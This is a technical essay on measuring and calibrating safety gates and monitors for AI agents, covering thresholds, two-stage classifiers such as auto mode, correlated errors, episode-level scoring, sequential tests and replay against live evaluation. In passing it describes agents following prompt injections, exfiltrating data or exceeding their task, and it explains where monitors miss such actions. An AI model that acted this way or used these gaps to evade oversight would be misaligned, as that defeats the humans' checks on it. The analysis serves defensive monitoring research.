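Suppose one gate catches 90% of unsafe actions and blocks 5% of safe ones, while another catches 80% and blocks 0.5%. These could be the same classifier at two thresholds. To see which of two classifiers is better, an evaluator can set both to the same false-positive rate and compare recall. That rate should be one users would accept, probably well under 1% for a coding agent.

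Makers of antivirus software already compare detectors in this way, according to *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023). *Cost Curves* (2006) quotes an argument that a score averaged over all possible costs, such as AUROC, is "worthless" if two classifiers' curves cross and the real costs are known to put the threshold on one side of the crossing.

Lan and colleagues' results show that an average can hide large variation. They tested four detectors on 47,611 texts. The detectors were GPT-5.5, two sizes of Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, and Jev, a commercial model trained to output probabilities for automated decisions.

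| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at threshold 0.5 | False-positive rate at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.897 | 8.4% | 82.9% | 13.0% |
| Jev | 0.871 | 12.5% | 35.1% | 4.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.757 | 1.2% | 6.8% | 10.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.714 | 0.9% | 9.2% | 14.3% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest AUROC, but Jev catches more attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. The two Prompt Guard models do about as well as chance at that rate, since flagging 1% of all texts at random would catch 1% of attacks. At the default threshold of 0.5 they do worse than chance, because they flag a larger share of harmless texts than of attacks. Even Jev would be of little use where attacks are rare. If 0.1% of texts were attacks, about 1% of its alarms at the 1% false-positive rate would be genuine.

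Attacks made up 88.2% of the test set, which doesn't by itself change recall or the false-positive rate, but the sources of the texts affect both. About 86% of the attacks came from one benchmark, BIPIA, which hides instructions in outside content such as web pages. About 97% of the harmless texts came from PIDS-Bench, which deliberately includes harmless text that looks like an attack. A 1% false-positive rate allowed only 56 false alarms among the 5,630 harmless texts, and these lookalikes could easily account for all of them. On ordinary text, the detectors might catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

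Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* model card reports much higher recall for the same two models. On Meta's own test, recall at 1% false positives was 97.5% for the larger model and 88.7% for the smaller one, compared with 1.2% and 0.9% here. Fixing the false-positive rate makes gates comparable only when they are tested on the same data.

*Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) argues that recall is too optimistic when evaluators pick the threshold after seeing the test results, because in real use nobody knows exactly which threshold will give a 1% false-positive rate. The paper instead fixes the threshold in advance and, if the actual false-positive rate exceeds the target, subtracts from recall the excess divided by the target. A detector with 90% recall and an actual rate of 0.11% scores 0.8 if the target was 0.1%,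 but −9.1 if the target was 0.01%.

### Thresholds and new kinds of violation

A setting that works on one kind of violation may fail on another. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier built to detect harmful content, as a judge of agent actions. On a curated set of 60 tool calls, it caught 85% of the violations and blocked 9% of the harmless calls. On AgentDojo items, it caught 54% of the injections and blocked 10% of the harmless tasks.

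The miss rate rose from 15% to 46%, while the false-positive rate hardly changed. A team that watched only for complaints about false blocks would not have noticed the increase. Llama Guard 3 outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", so the developer can't lower a threshold to bring the miss rate back down.

Ray's explanation is that categories of harmful content only partly cover violations of an agent's policy. The format of the AgentDojo items may also have contributed. The 35 attackers' goals and 97 user tasks were written as plain instructions, without the tool calls or the conversation, and some of the attackers' goals look harmless unless the judge knows who wrote them. The sample is also small, since 54% of the 35 attackers' goals is only 19.

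Ray also tested judges that give scores, so the threshold can be set for a target miss rate. Ray used half of the AgentDojo items to choose the threshold and the other half to test it. With a 10% target, a judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of injections but blocked 78% of the harmless tasks. With a 5% target, the method set every judge to block everything, because half of the 35 injections is too few to support any other threshold.

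Some changes disrupt a threshold much less. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) studies a trigger that decides when an assistant should offer help. A threshold chosen with four language models and applied to a fifth scored an average of 0.4 F1 points lower than one tuned for the fifth. This suggests that a threshold may survive a change of agent model, but it provides little evidence about new kinds of harm, because the test events stayed the same and only the model acting on the trigger changed.

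A developer can guard against poor transfer by checking each kind of violation separately. *Learning What to Skip* (2026), which is about skipping unnecessary steps in multi-agent systems, accepts a threshold only if it meets the target on every source of calibration data. The same rule would help with gates. Suppose a threshold misses 5% of 900 exfiltration attempts and 40% of 100 overeager actions. The pooled miss rate is 8.5%, which meets a 10% target, but separate checks would reject the threshold because it misses too many overeager actions. Separate checks can't protect against a kind of violation that is missing from the data.

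### Auto mode's two stages

Auto mode's first stage gives no score, so it has no numerical threshold to adjust. Its instruction to err toward blocking acts like a low threshold. The second stage sees only the flagged actions and receives the same prompt with a different final instruction. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage and for the full pipeline, from which we can work out the second stage's effect.

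| | Ordinary calls | Real overeager actions | Synthetic exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by stage 1 | 8.5% | 93.4% | 98.2% |
| Blocked by the full pipeline | 0.4% | 83% | 94.3% |
| Share of flagged actions that stage 2 keeps blocked | 4.7% | 88.9% | 96.0% |

The last row is the second row divided by the first. Stage 2 releases about 95% of the safe actions that stage 1 flagged, but it also releases about 11% of the overeager ones. The 11% is rough because stage 1 flagged only about 49 of the 52 overeager actions, and stage 2 released five or six of those. Stage 1's 6.6% miss rate doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 52 actions, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

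In the running example, stage 1 flags about 8,490 safe actions and 93 unsafe ones, so only about 1% of its flags are correct. Stage 2 blocks 400 of those safe actions and 83 of the unsafe ones, which raises precision to 17%. It reasons through fewer than 9% of the actions that reach the classifier, which limits the compute needed.

Stage 2 therefore removes about 8,090 false blocks but adds about 10 misses. This is worthwhile if a miss is less harmful than about 780 false blocks. Using the earlier figures of 500 minutes lost per miss and 1 minute per false block, the full pipeline loses 8,900 minutes, while stage 1 alone would lose about 11,800. If 1% of actions were unsafe, the limit would fall to about 77 false blocks per miss.

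Stage 2 is more useful in long sessions than this comparison shows. With stage 1 alone, false blocks would reach auto mode's limit of 20 per session after about 235 safe actions on average, compared with 5,000 with both stages.

### The limit on recall

Stage 2 only decides whether to release actions that stage 1 flagged, so the pipeline's recall can't exceed stage 1's 93.4%. To raise that limit, Anthropic would have to make stage 1 flag more actions, which would give stage 2 more actions to check.

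How expensive this is depends on how well the cheap stage ranks the cases. *WebOverlay* (2026) measured it for a system that detects pop-ups and other overlays on web pages, with a small neural network deciding which of 2,364 pages to pass to a better model:

| Threshold of the first stage | Pages passed on | Overlays lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98.9% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 88.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.30 | 62.6% | 21.0% |
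| 0.40 | 46.7% | 31.0% |
| 0.50 | 36.4% | 39.8% |

Halving the better model's work meant permanently losing nearly a third of the overlays. The paper recommends running the better model on every page when misses matter. Auto mode's first stage does far better on its own task. It sends less than 9% of actions to the next stage, and those include 93.4% of the unsafe ones.

Kramár and colleagues use a cascade with two thresholds. Their probe allows a request with a low score, blocks one with a high score, and sends anything in between to a language model. Because the probe can block a request on its own, the cascade can catch attacks that the language model alone would miss, but it still allows any attack that the probe scores below the lower threshold. In their tests, the cascade had a lower miss rate than the language model alone while using that model less than 10% of the time, though the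 error bars were wide.

Sending the middle band of scores to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer is good. Lan and colleagues assign illustrative penalties of 1 to a false positive, 100 to a miss and 0.5 to a review. With a perfect reviewer, the gate should allow inputs whose probability of being harmful is below 0.5%, block those above 50% and send the rest for review. Their actual reviewer was GPT-5.5 at the threshold that flagged 98.6% of harmless texts. To reduce the miss rate to 1%, each of the three gates had to send more than 91.8% of inputs to this reviewer, and the combined systems then flagged between 40.6% and 45.8% of harmless texts.

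### Why stage rates can't be multiplied

Multiplying the rates of two stages tested separately can give the wrong rates for the pipeline, because the stages' decisions may be correlated. Suppose stage 2, tested alone on all actions, blocked 0.4% of safe ones. Multiplying by stage 1's 8.5% predicts a false-positive rate of 0.034%, or 34 false blocks in the running example. But if stage 1 flags every safe action that stage 2 would block, the actual number is 400. Similarly, if stage 2 alone had a recall of 83%, multiplying would predict 78% for the pipeline, but the actual recall could be as high as 83%.

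Multiplying the two stages' rates is valid only if stage 2's rates were measured on the actions that stage 1 flagged, as the 4.7% and 88.9% in the table for auto mode were. Those two rates would probably be wrong if stage 2 ran without stage 1.

The two stages' errors are especially unlikely to be independent in auto mode, because both stages use the same model and nearly the same prompt. A remark that one stage mistakes for the user's consent may well mislead the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, particularly if they share a developer or a base architecture.

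Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for two leading models from different companies and 0.07 for one of the leading models and a smaller open-weight model.

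Shared errors are more dangerous when either of two layers can block an action, because developers may then count on one layer to catch what the other misses. If each layer misses 8% of unsafe actions and their errors are independent, 0.64% get past both. If joint misses were 7.7 times as common as that, 4.9% would get past both. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) states that adding a monitor that uses more compute to one that uses less should help as long as their errors are sufficiently uncorrelated. Anthropic argues that auto mode's scan of tool outputs and its action classifier reinforce each other. That is plausible because the two read different material, but measuring how much they do so requires testing them together.

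Anthropic's experiment with planted commands tests whether a person and a gate make independent mistakes. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused 13.6% of all commands. If the mistakes had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, but Anthropic reports that they refused 6. Asking these testers to review everything auto mode allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

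## From verdicts on actions to results for episodes

The error rates so far are for single verdicts, but a gate may judge hundreds of actions in an episode. Even a small chance of a false block on each action can make at least one false block likely during the episode. Miss rates are harder to convert into episode results, because those results depend on what an evaluator counts as catching an unsafe episode.

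### How false blocks accumulate

Suppose a gate blocks a share *p* of safe actions, and an episode contains *n* of them. The gate allows any one safe action with probability 1 − *p*. If its verdicts are independent, it allows all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of at least one false block = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| False-positive rate per action | 25 safe actions | 100 safe actions | 500 safe actions |
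|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 22.1% |
| 0.4% | 10% | 33% | 86.5% |
| 5% | 72% | 99.4% | almost 100% |

If the 100,000 actions in the running example came from 1,000 episodes of 100 actions each, the 400 false blocks would fall in about 330 of the episodes, because about 60 episodes would have more than one. A gate that allows 99.6% of safe actions would therefore interrupt about a third of the episodes.

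In Gusto's case, 10% of sessions contain a denial, but we can't use the formula to work back from that to a false-positive rate because Anthropic doesn't report how many actions a session contains. If every denial were a mistake, the rate would be about 1% for sessions of 10 actions, 0.1% for 100 actions and 0.02% for 500. Some of the denials were presumably correct, so the actual rate would be lower than these figures.

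The share of sessions with a false block depends on how safe actions are distributed across sessions, as well as on the average number per session. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, if every session had 26 safe actions, 9.9% of sessions would have at least one false block. If 90% of sessions had 5 safe actions and the rest had 215, the average would still be 26, but only 7.6% of sessions would have a false block. The share is lower because most false blocks would occur in the long sessions, some of which would have more than one.

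### Errors that cluster

The formula also assumes that false blocks are independent. In practice, they tend to cluster, because an agent often repeats similar commands within an episode and the gate reads much of the same conversation each time. If the gate misreads a project's rules, it may block every deployment command in that episode. Agents that retry blocked commands add to the clustering.

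Suppose a gate blocks 40 of the 100 safe actions in 1% of episodes and none in the others. Its false-positive rate is still 0.4%, but only 1% of episodes have a false block, instead of the 33% that the formula predicts. Fewer users are affected, but each affected episode has 40 blocks, and auto mode goes back to manual approval at 20.

For episodes of 100 safe actions, a false-positive rate of 0.4% can mean false blocks in anywhere from 0.4% to 40% of episodes. The share is lowest when the gate blocks every action in a few episodes and none in the rest, and highest when it never makes more than one false block per episode. An evaluator with records of complete episodes can measure the over-block rate directly, as the share of safe episodes with at least one block.

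### Three rules for an unsafe episode

An unsafe episode usually contains safe actions too, often before the agent does anything wrong. Evaluators use three different rules to decide whether a gate caught such an episode:

- The *any-flag rule* gives credit if the gate flags any action in the episode, safe or unsafe.
- The *onset rule* gives credit only if the gate flags something at or after the first unsafe action.
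- The *prevention rule* gives credit only if the gate stops the first unsafe action before it runs.

If an episode has three unsafe actions and a gate misses each one independently with a probability of 17%, it misses all three with a probability of 0.17³, or 0.5%. The gate flags at least one in the other 99.5% of episodes, which satisfies both the any-flag rule and the onset rule. It satisfies the prevention rule in only 83% of episodes, because in 16.5% it stops a later unsafe action only after the first has run.

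The right rule for scoring an episode depends on the harm. If the first unsafe action deletes a database, blocking the second is too late. If the agent would leak a customer list by finding it, compressing it and uploading it to a stranger's server, blocking any of the three steps prevents the leak.

The 99.5% is also too high if the gate's misses are correlated. A gate that misjudges what the user agreed to could easily make the same mistake on all three actions. If it always did, it would catch 83% of the episodes under every rule.

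Another problem with the any-flag rule is that it rewards false positives. The table shows the share of unsafe episodes that count as caught when a single unsafe action follows a number of safe ones. Both gates block 0.4% of safe actions.

| Safe actions before the unsafe one | Gate that misses every unsafe action, any-flag rule | Gate that catches 83%, any-flag rule | Gate that catches 83%, prevention rule |
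|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 83% | 83% |
| 100 | 33% | 88.6% | 83% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 97.7% | 83% |

A gate that never recognizes an unsafe action can thus appear to catch 86.5% of unsafe episodes if they are long enough. A higher false-positive rate would raise its score further. Trębacz and colleagues report 96.1% recall for Auto-review on MonitoringBench under the any-flag rule, so accidental flags may account for some of that recall.

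An accidental flag prevents the harm if it ends the episode, but it also ends legitimate work. When auto mode wrongly blocks an action, however, the agent normally continues and can still reach the unsafe action.

### AgentPolicyForge

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both actions and episodes. It tests guards that check an agent's tool calls against an organization's written policy, such as a $500 limit on transfers. Every violation in the test uses a permitted tool in a forbidden way, so a guard can't succeed by learning which tools to reject. The main test, called in-domain, has 1,070 episodes containing 3,521 calls, and half of the episodes include a violation.

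The study uses two measures for whole episodes. The attack success rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which at least one violating call runs before any block. Over-block is the share of safe episodes with at least one blocked call. A block that comes after a violation has run doesn't count as stopping the attack, so the attack success rate nearly matches the prevention rule. They differ because the test stops at the first block, so an accidental block on an earlier safe call also counts as stopping the attack. Episodes average only 3.3 calls, so this has few chances to happen.

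The researchers trained a guard based on Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, over ten rounds. In each round, another model used a stored list of attack strategies to write requests designed to provoke violations. The researchers then trained the guard on examples of violating and compliant calls. The list stayed fixed in one version and grew in the other as the attacking model found new strategies.

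Besides "block", the guard can give a less severe answer, "verify". In the main results, only "block" counts as stopping a call, but in a second analysis of the same answers, "verify" does too.

| Guard | Attack success, "block" only | Over-block, "block" only | Attack success, "verify" also blocks | Over-block, "verify" also blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 14.6% |
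| Trained, fixed list | 10.8% | 6.7% | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| Trained, growing list | 8.2% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 12.5% |

Training the guard with the growing list instead of the fixed list reduces attack success by about a quarter when only "block" stops a call, but the advantage disappears when "verify" also stops a call. Of the 15 attacks that only the guard trained with the growing list stopped, the other guard had answered "verify" in 13. The growing list mostly changed whether the guard answered "verify" or "block" to violations that both versions recognized.

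Shang and colleagues argue that a stricter blocking rule can't replace training, because the trained guard also does better than the untrained one when "verify" counts as a block. That is true, but the gain is mainly in fewer false blocks. The trained guard over-blocked 67 safe episodes, compared with 78 for the untrained guard, while successful attacks fell only from 17 to 16. Whether to count "verify" as a block should depend on what it would lead to in practice, which the study did not test. If it sent the call to a careful reviewer, for example, the guard would stop more attacks than the "block"-only results suggest.

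The study's results also show how far off the accumulation formula can be. Clef-Flash, a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, wrongly blocked 4.7% of compliant calls. Over 3.3 calls, the formula predicts a false block in 14.6% of safe episodes; the actual figure was 12.2%. PolicyGuard-4B, a guard model unrelated to the PolicyGuard filter for coding agents, wrongly blocked 2.4% of compliant calls. The formula predicts a false block in 7.8% of safe episodes, but only 2.8% had one.

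PolicyGuard-4B's false blocks may have clustered in a few safe episodes. They may also have fallen mostly in unsafe episodes, whose compliant calls count toward the per-call rate but not toward over-block. This could happen if a suspicious request led the guard to block harmless calls along with the violation.

### Longer episodes in VIOLA

Shang and colleagues also tried their trained guard on VIOLA, a benchmark of recorded runs in which several agents work together. Its 114 episodes contain 1,709 calls, or about 15 each. The guard flagged 12 of the 18 safe episodes (67%), compared with 7.5% in the main test.

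Longer episodes explain part of this increase. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of about 7% per call would flag two-thirds of episodes with 15 calls. The task was also different, since the guard reviewed calls after they had run and could see their outputs. The researchers had adapted the guard to VIOLA using half of the data. Eighteen safe episodes are also too few to give a precise rate.

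For unsafe episodes, the VIOLA test uses the any-flag rule, and the guard caught 78 of 96, or 81%. But it also flagged 67% of safe episodes, so the 81% is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. A guard that ignored the content of the calls and flagged 67% of all episodes at random would have a catch rate only 15 percentage points lower. The guard's F1 score of 83.9% is also weak evidence, because flagging all 114 episodes would have scored 91.4%.

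### Whether early flags deserve credit

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the any-flag rule. Its "safety rate" is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guard intervenes at least once, and its false-positive rate is the same share for safe episodes. The guard is a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the episode and, before each action, estimates whether the action is hazardous and whether danger is building up.

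A separate measure rewards early intervention by counting the share of unsafe episodes in which the guard first intervenes strictly before the first hazardous action. On the SafetyDrift benchmark, DreamGuard scored 96.3% on both this measure and the safety rate, and it intervened an average of 3.6 steps before the hazard. None of those early interventions would earn credit under the onset rule.

Lin and colleagues reward early blocks because steps that look routine on their own can together indicate that a harmful one is coming. For example, an agent might locate an internal file, move it to a shared folder and then create a public link. Stopping the agent at the second step would prevent the leak, but it would also interrupt any user who only wanted to move the file.

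A guard's early flags may reflect chance rather than foresight if it also flags many safe episodes. On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard flagged only 3.7% of safe episodes, so chance can't explain its early interventions. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark of security risks, a version of DreamGuard that skipped the first stage of training flagged every unsafe episode and intervened early in 63.0% of them. The full system flagged 77.2% and intervened early in 34.8%. But the partly trained version also flagged 92.0% of safe episodes, compared with 9.8% for the full system, so its higher early intervention rate is misleading.

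*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) gives early flags no credit. Its benchmark contains 9,429 coding episodes, which language models wrote based on 127 patterns of real incidents, such as secretly copying passwords or installing a hidden back door. In each unsafe episode, a label marks the first step at which the agent goes beyond its task. Many unsafe episodes have a safe counterpart with the same task.

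The study's main measure is the early intervention rate. This is the share of flagged unsafe episodes in which the detector's first flag comes at the first unsafe step or within the next three. The main test used 108 unsafe and 108 safe episodes based on incident patterns that the researchers had not used to develop the detectors.

| Detector | Unsafe episodes flagged | Safe episodes flagged | Early intervention rate | Unsafe episodes flagged in time |
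|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 pattern-matching rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | 20% |
| Rules, then a model for unclear steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | 30% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | 85% |

The last column is the product of the share of unsafe episodes flagged and the early intervention rate. The pattern-matching rules have a recall of 86.1% under the any-flag rule, but their early intervention rate is no better than the 0.24 that a detector would get by flagging a random step in every episode. On average, the pattern-matching rules fired five steps before the agent did anything wrong, because they matched code that also appears in ordinary work.

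Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors in general are unsuitable for real-time use. They tested only two sets of rules, so their evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The results do show that a recall of 86.1% can come largely from false alarms.

The early intervention rate can mislead without recall, because it excludes episodes the detector missed. OpenAI's o4-mini had a rate of 0.97, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4.1-mini, but it flagged only 88% of unsafe episodes. Both models flagged about 85% of all unsafe episodes in time.

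A flag even one step after the first unsafe action comes too late for an action gate to prevent it, so the three-step window is generous. On a larger set of 1,278 episodes, GPT-4.1-mini's early intervention rate rose as the window widened, from 0.34 with one extra step to 0.59 with three and 0.91 with ten.

On the larger set, the pattern-matching rules flagged 18.6% of safe episodes, compared with 77.8% on the smaller set, while GPT-4.1-mini flagged 36.4%, compared with 5.6%. The rules therefore had a much higher false-positive rate than GPT-4.1-mini on the smaller set but a lower one on the larger set. Felicia and colleagues attribute this to the larger set's safe episodes, which came from the same templates they had used to write the rules. The rules' early intervention rate was low on both sets, at 0.26 on the larger one, so the finding about their timing is more reliable than either false-positive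 rate.

*PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,139 episodes, distinguishes useful flags from accidental ones. It treats stopping too early and stopping too late as separate errors, and marks two points in an episode. In one example, the first point is a warning from the environment that the files the agent is working on are critical, and the second is the agent's command to skip confirmation and delete them all. A flag before the warning would have no visible justification, while a flag between the warning and the command would be justified and in time. This method is fairer to a guard like DreamGuard than the onset rule, but it requires annotators to agree on when the danger became visible.

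### Pooling actions or averaging episodes

An evaluator can summarize verdicts from many episodes either by pooling all the actions and calculating one rate, or by calculating a rate for each episode and averaging those rates.

Suppose a gate makes 1 false block among 10 safe actions in a short episode and 3 among 990 in a long one. The pooled false-positive rate is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. The two episodes' rates are 10% and 0.3%, which average about 5%. The over-block rate is 100%, because both episodes contain a false block.

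The pooled rate gives the long episode 99 times the weight of the short one. Pooling works for predicting the total number of false blocks a company's agents will cause, as long as the mix of episodes stays the same. Averaging gives each episode equal weight, so it better describes a typical episode, but a single error in a very short episode can change the average a lot.

The choice can affect recall even more. Suppose a test has ten unsafe episodes. In nine of them, the agent attempts one unsafe action and the gate blocks it. In the tenth, the agent deletes 41 files one at a time and the gate allows every deletion. Pooled recall is 9/50, or 18%, while recall averaged across episodes is 90%.

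If each deleted file is a separate loss, the 18% better reflects how much harm the gate prevented. But all 41 misses may come from one misreading of the user's request. In that case, the 90% is a better guide to how the gate would handle a new request. The 50 actions also provide much less independent evidence than 50 unrelated actions would.

Papers don't always make clear which method they use to calculate a rate. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends reporting how often agents violate constraints along with outcomes such as task success. A "constraint violation rate" could be a share of actions, a share of episodes or an average of the rates for each episode. Papers need to state the denominator, as Shang and colleagues do when they report recall and false positives by call, and attack success and over-block by episode.

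### Setting a threshold for whole episodes

A developer can set a limit on the over-block rate and then choose a threshold that meets it. To keep false blocks to 5% of episodes with 100 independent safe actions, the false-positive rate per action must be 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.05%, which is an eighth of auto mode's 0.4%. For episodes of 500 actions, the rate must be about 0.01%.

Dividing 5% by 100 also gives 0.05%, and this works even if the errors are correlated, because the chance of at least one false block can't exceed the sum of the chances for each action. But if the false blocks cluster, far fewer than 5% of episodes will have one. The threshold is then higher than necessary, and the gate misses unsafe actions it could have caught.

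Calibrating on complete safe episodes avoids this problem. A safe episode has a false block only if its highest-scoring action exceeds the threshold, so the developer needs just the highest score from each episode. With 99 safe episodes, the developer can rank these scores from lowest to highest and use the 95th as the threshold. A new safe episode of the same kind then has about a 5% chance of a false block, regardless of how the scores within an episode are related.

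DreamGuard sets its thresholds in this way, and its results show that it can flag many more safe episodes when the new episodes are not "of the same kind". With thresholds calibrated on SafetyDrift, it flagged 3.7% of that benchmark's safe test episodes, but 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4% of safe episodes on three other benchmarks. Longer episodes alone could cause such an increase, since each additional action is another chance to exceed a threshold.

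*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses sequential testing, a branch of statistics for checking data repeatedly as it arrives. Ordinary tests allow a certain chance of a false alarm at each check, so the overall chance of a false alarm grows with every check. A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if the length of the episode isn't known in advance.

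E-valuator works with any model that scores an agent's progress after each step. It divides how likely the scores so far would be in a failing run by how likely they would be in a successful one. This ratio starts at 1 and rises as the scores look more like those of a failing run. If the ratio is exact, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 in a successful run. By the same mathematics, a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game without borrowing has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding $20, no matter how long they play.

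In practice, E-valuator has to estimate the ratio from past runs, so a threshold of 20 no longer guarantees the limit on false alarms. It therefore sets the threshold from the highest ratio in each successful calibration run, with a margin for chance. With the study's settings, a 5% limit on false alarms requires at least 116 successful runs for this step. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm.

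The researchers set a 40% limit on false alarms for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps to answer. Using the raw scores as probabilities led to false alarms in 60% of successful runs. E-valuator kept them to 31% and caught 78% of failing runs. A calibrated threshold on the raw scores also stayed within the limit, at 12%, but caught only 36% of failing runs. All of the study's tests concern right and wrong answers, and Sadhuka and colleagues mention unsafe episodes only as a possible future use.

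*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared E-valuator with a single threshold on the raw score, calibrated on complete sequences, using harmful text as well as mathematics. The simple threshold was competitive overall and raised its alarms earlier. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, a version of E-valuator caught more unsafe cases than any other method, but still fewer than 80% of them. On another set of harmful text, the simple threshold did best and caught nearly all the unsafe cases. The scores for that set came from a model trained on similar data, so the quality of the scores seems to matter more than the choice of statistical method.

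*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a related test to coding agents. Its system learns simple rules, such as "the agent repeated an earlier action and the tool call failed", and stops a run when the rules have matched often enough. In a test on software tasks, it saved 34% of the tokens the agent would have used, but it also stopped 13.6% of the runs it should have left alone. Like most of the work on E-valuator, this study concerns runs that fail, not runs that do harm.

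A failing run often shows repeated signs of trouble, which a sequential test can add up. But an unsafe action may come without warning after many ordinary ones, and accumulated evidence could then make a gate slower to react. Suppose each ordinary action multiplies E-valuator's ratio by 0.97. After 100 of them, the ratio is about 0.05, so a single unsafe action would have to raise it about 420-fold to reach a threshold of 20, compared with 20-fold at the start of the episode. A threshold on each action's own score, calibrated on the highest scores of complete episodes, limits false blocks without making late unsafe actions harder to stop.

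## Replayed logs and live runs

An evaluator can calibrate a threshold by replaying recorded episodes, without running the agent again. During replay, the classifier judges each recorded action, but its decisions don't affect later actions. In a live run, the classifier controls a working agent, which reacts to every block. Replay is cheaper and easier to repeat, but a recording doesn't show what the agent would have done after different decisions.

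### Where a recording stops being valid

Suppose an agent takes 40 actions without a gate, and an evaluator later runs the recorded actions through a gate. The gate allows the first 11 and blocks the twelfth, a command that deletes a folder. In the recording, the command ran, and actions 13 to 40 followed from the deletion. In a live run, the gate would have blocked the command, and the agent might have moved the folder, asked the user or tried a different command instead of continuing as recorded.

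If an older gate was active during the recording, the recording is valid for testing a new gate until the two first disagree. When the new gate allows a command the old one blocked, the recording doesn't contain the command's result or the agent's response to it.

The new gate can still classify actions 13 to 40, each with its recorded history, and its decisions can be used to estimate error rates per action. But they don't predict how the episode would go. Three blocks in a row in replay don't mean that a live agent would be blocked three times in a row, because it would have proposed something else after the first block. However, replaying safe episodes recorded without a gate does measure the over-block rate correctly, because that rate depends only on whether a safe episode has at least one false block.

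Replay is also the better way to compare two gates, because both receive the same actions with the same histories. Suppose gate A blocks 40 of 10,000 safe actions and gate B blocks 30, with 25 blocked by both. The gates differ on only 20 of these actions, few enough for a person to read. In two live runs, the agents would soon propose different actions, and the evaluator could no longer match them up. Replay can also test a gate on a destructive command without any risk that the command will run.

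### One guard tested both ways

The best guard on OSGuard's fixed actions, based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labeled 79.9% of them correctly. Its precision and F1 score for the "unsafe" label imply a recall of about 69%.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then used this guard to check a live agent's actions on 45 tasks with planted hazards. When the guard blocked an action, the agent received a short explanation and could propose up to two revised actions. If the guard blocked those too, the episode ended.

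| Outcome | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Finished safely | 28 | 28 |
| Finished unsafely | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped after failed retries | 0 | 2 |

With the guard, one unsafe run became safe, another unsafe run stopped, and one safe run also stopped, so the number of safe finishes stayed the same. The one improvement could have been by chance, since an agent can behave differently each time it attempts a task.

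The guard prevented at most 2 of 17 unsafe finishes, far fewer than expected from its 69% recall on the fixed set. Much of this gap is probably due to which actions the fixed set contains. Only 21 of its 128 unsafe actions came from tasks with planted hazards, where the guard was right just half the time. The 69% therefore mostly reflected easier examples, and it would have been a poor forecast for these 45 tasks even if the agent had not reacted to blocks.

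### What follows a block

After a block, the surrounding software can end the episode, return a reason and let the agent continue, or ask the user. The same verdict can lead to very different results depending on this choice.

*ToolSafe* compared two interventions, ending the episode and returning feedback, on the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo. Both tests used the same guard model, TS-Guard, and an agent based on GPT-4o.

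| After a block | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| End the episode | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Return feedback and continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Feedback doubled the share of completed tasks while attack success barely changed. The agent completed more tasks with feedback than with no guard, presumably because an agent that follows an attacker often abandons the user's task. The comparison is imperfect because the version that ended episodes also filtered incoming text, which may have caused some of those endings. The benefit also depends on the agent. With Qwen2.5-14B, feedback raised task completion only from 36.5% to 42.7%.

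The content of the guard's feedback also affects how often attacks succeed. In another *ToolSafe* test, the Qwen agent received either the guard's full analysis or only its safety rating. Attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time with the full analysis and 26.0% with the rating alone. Replay would give both versions the same score, because only the guard's message to the agent differs.

Agents may also ignore a warning. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested existing guards against prompt injection. The guards detected 58.6% of attacks on average, but fewer than 37.3% of the detected attacks were stopped, which is at most about 22% of all attacks. A gate that keeps a blocked action from running avoids part of this problem, but the agent may still pursue the attacker's goal in its next action.

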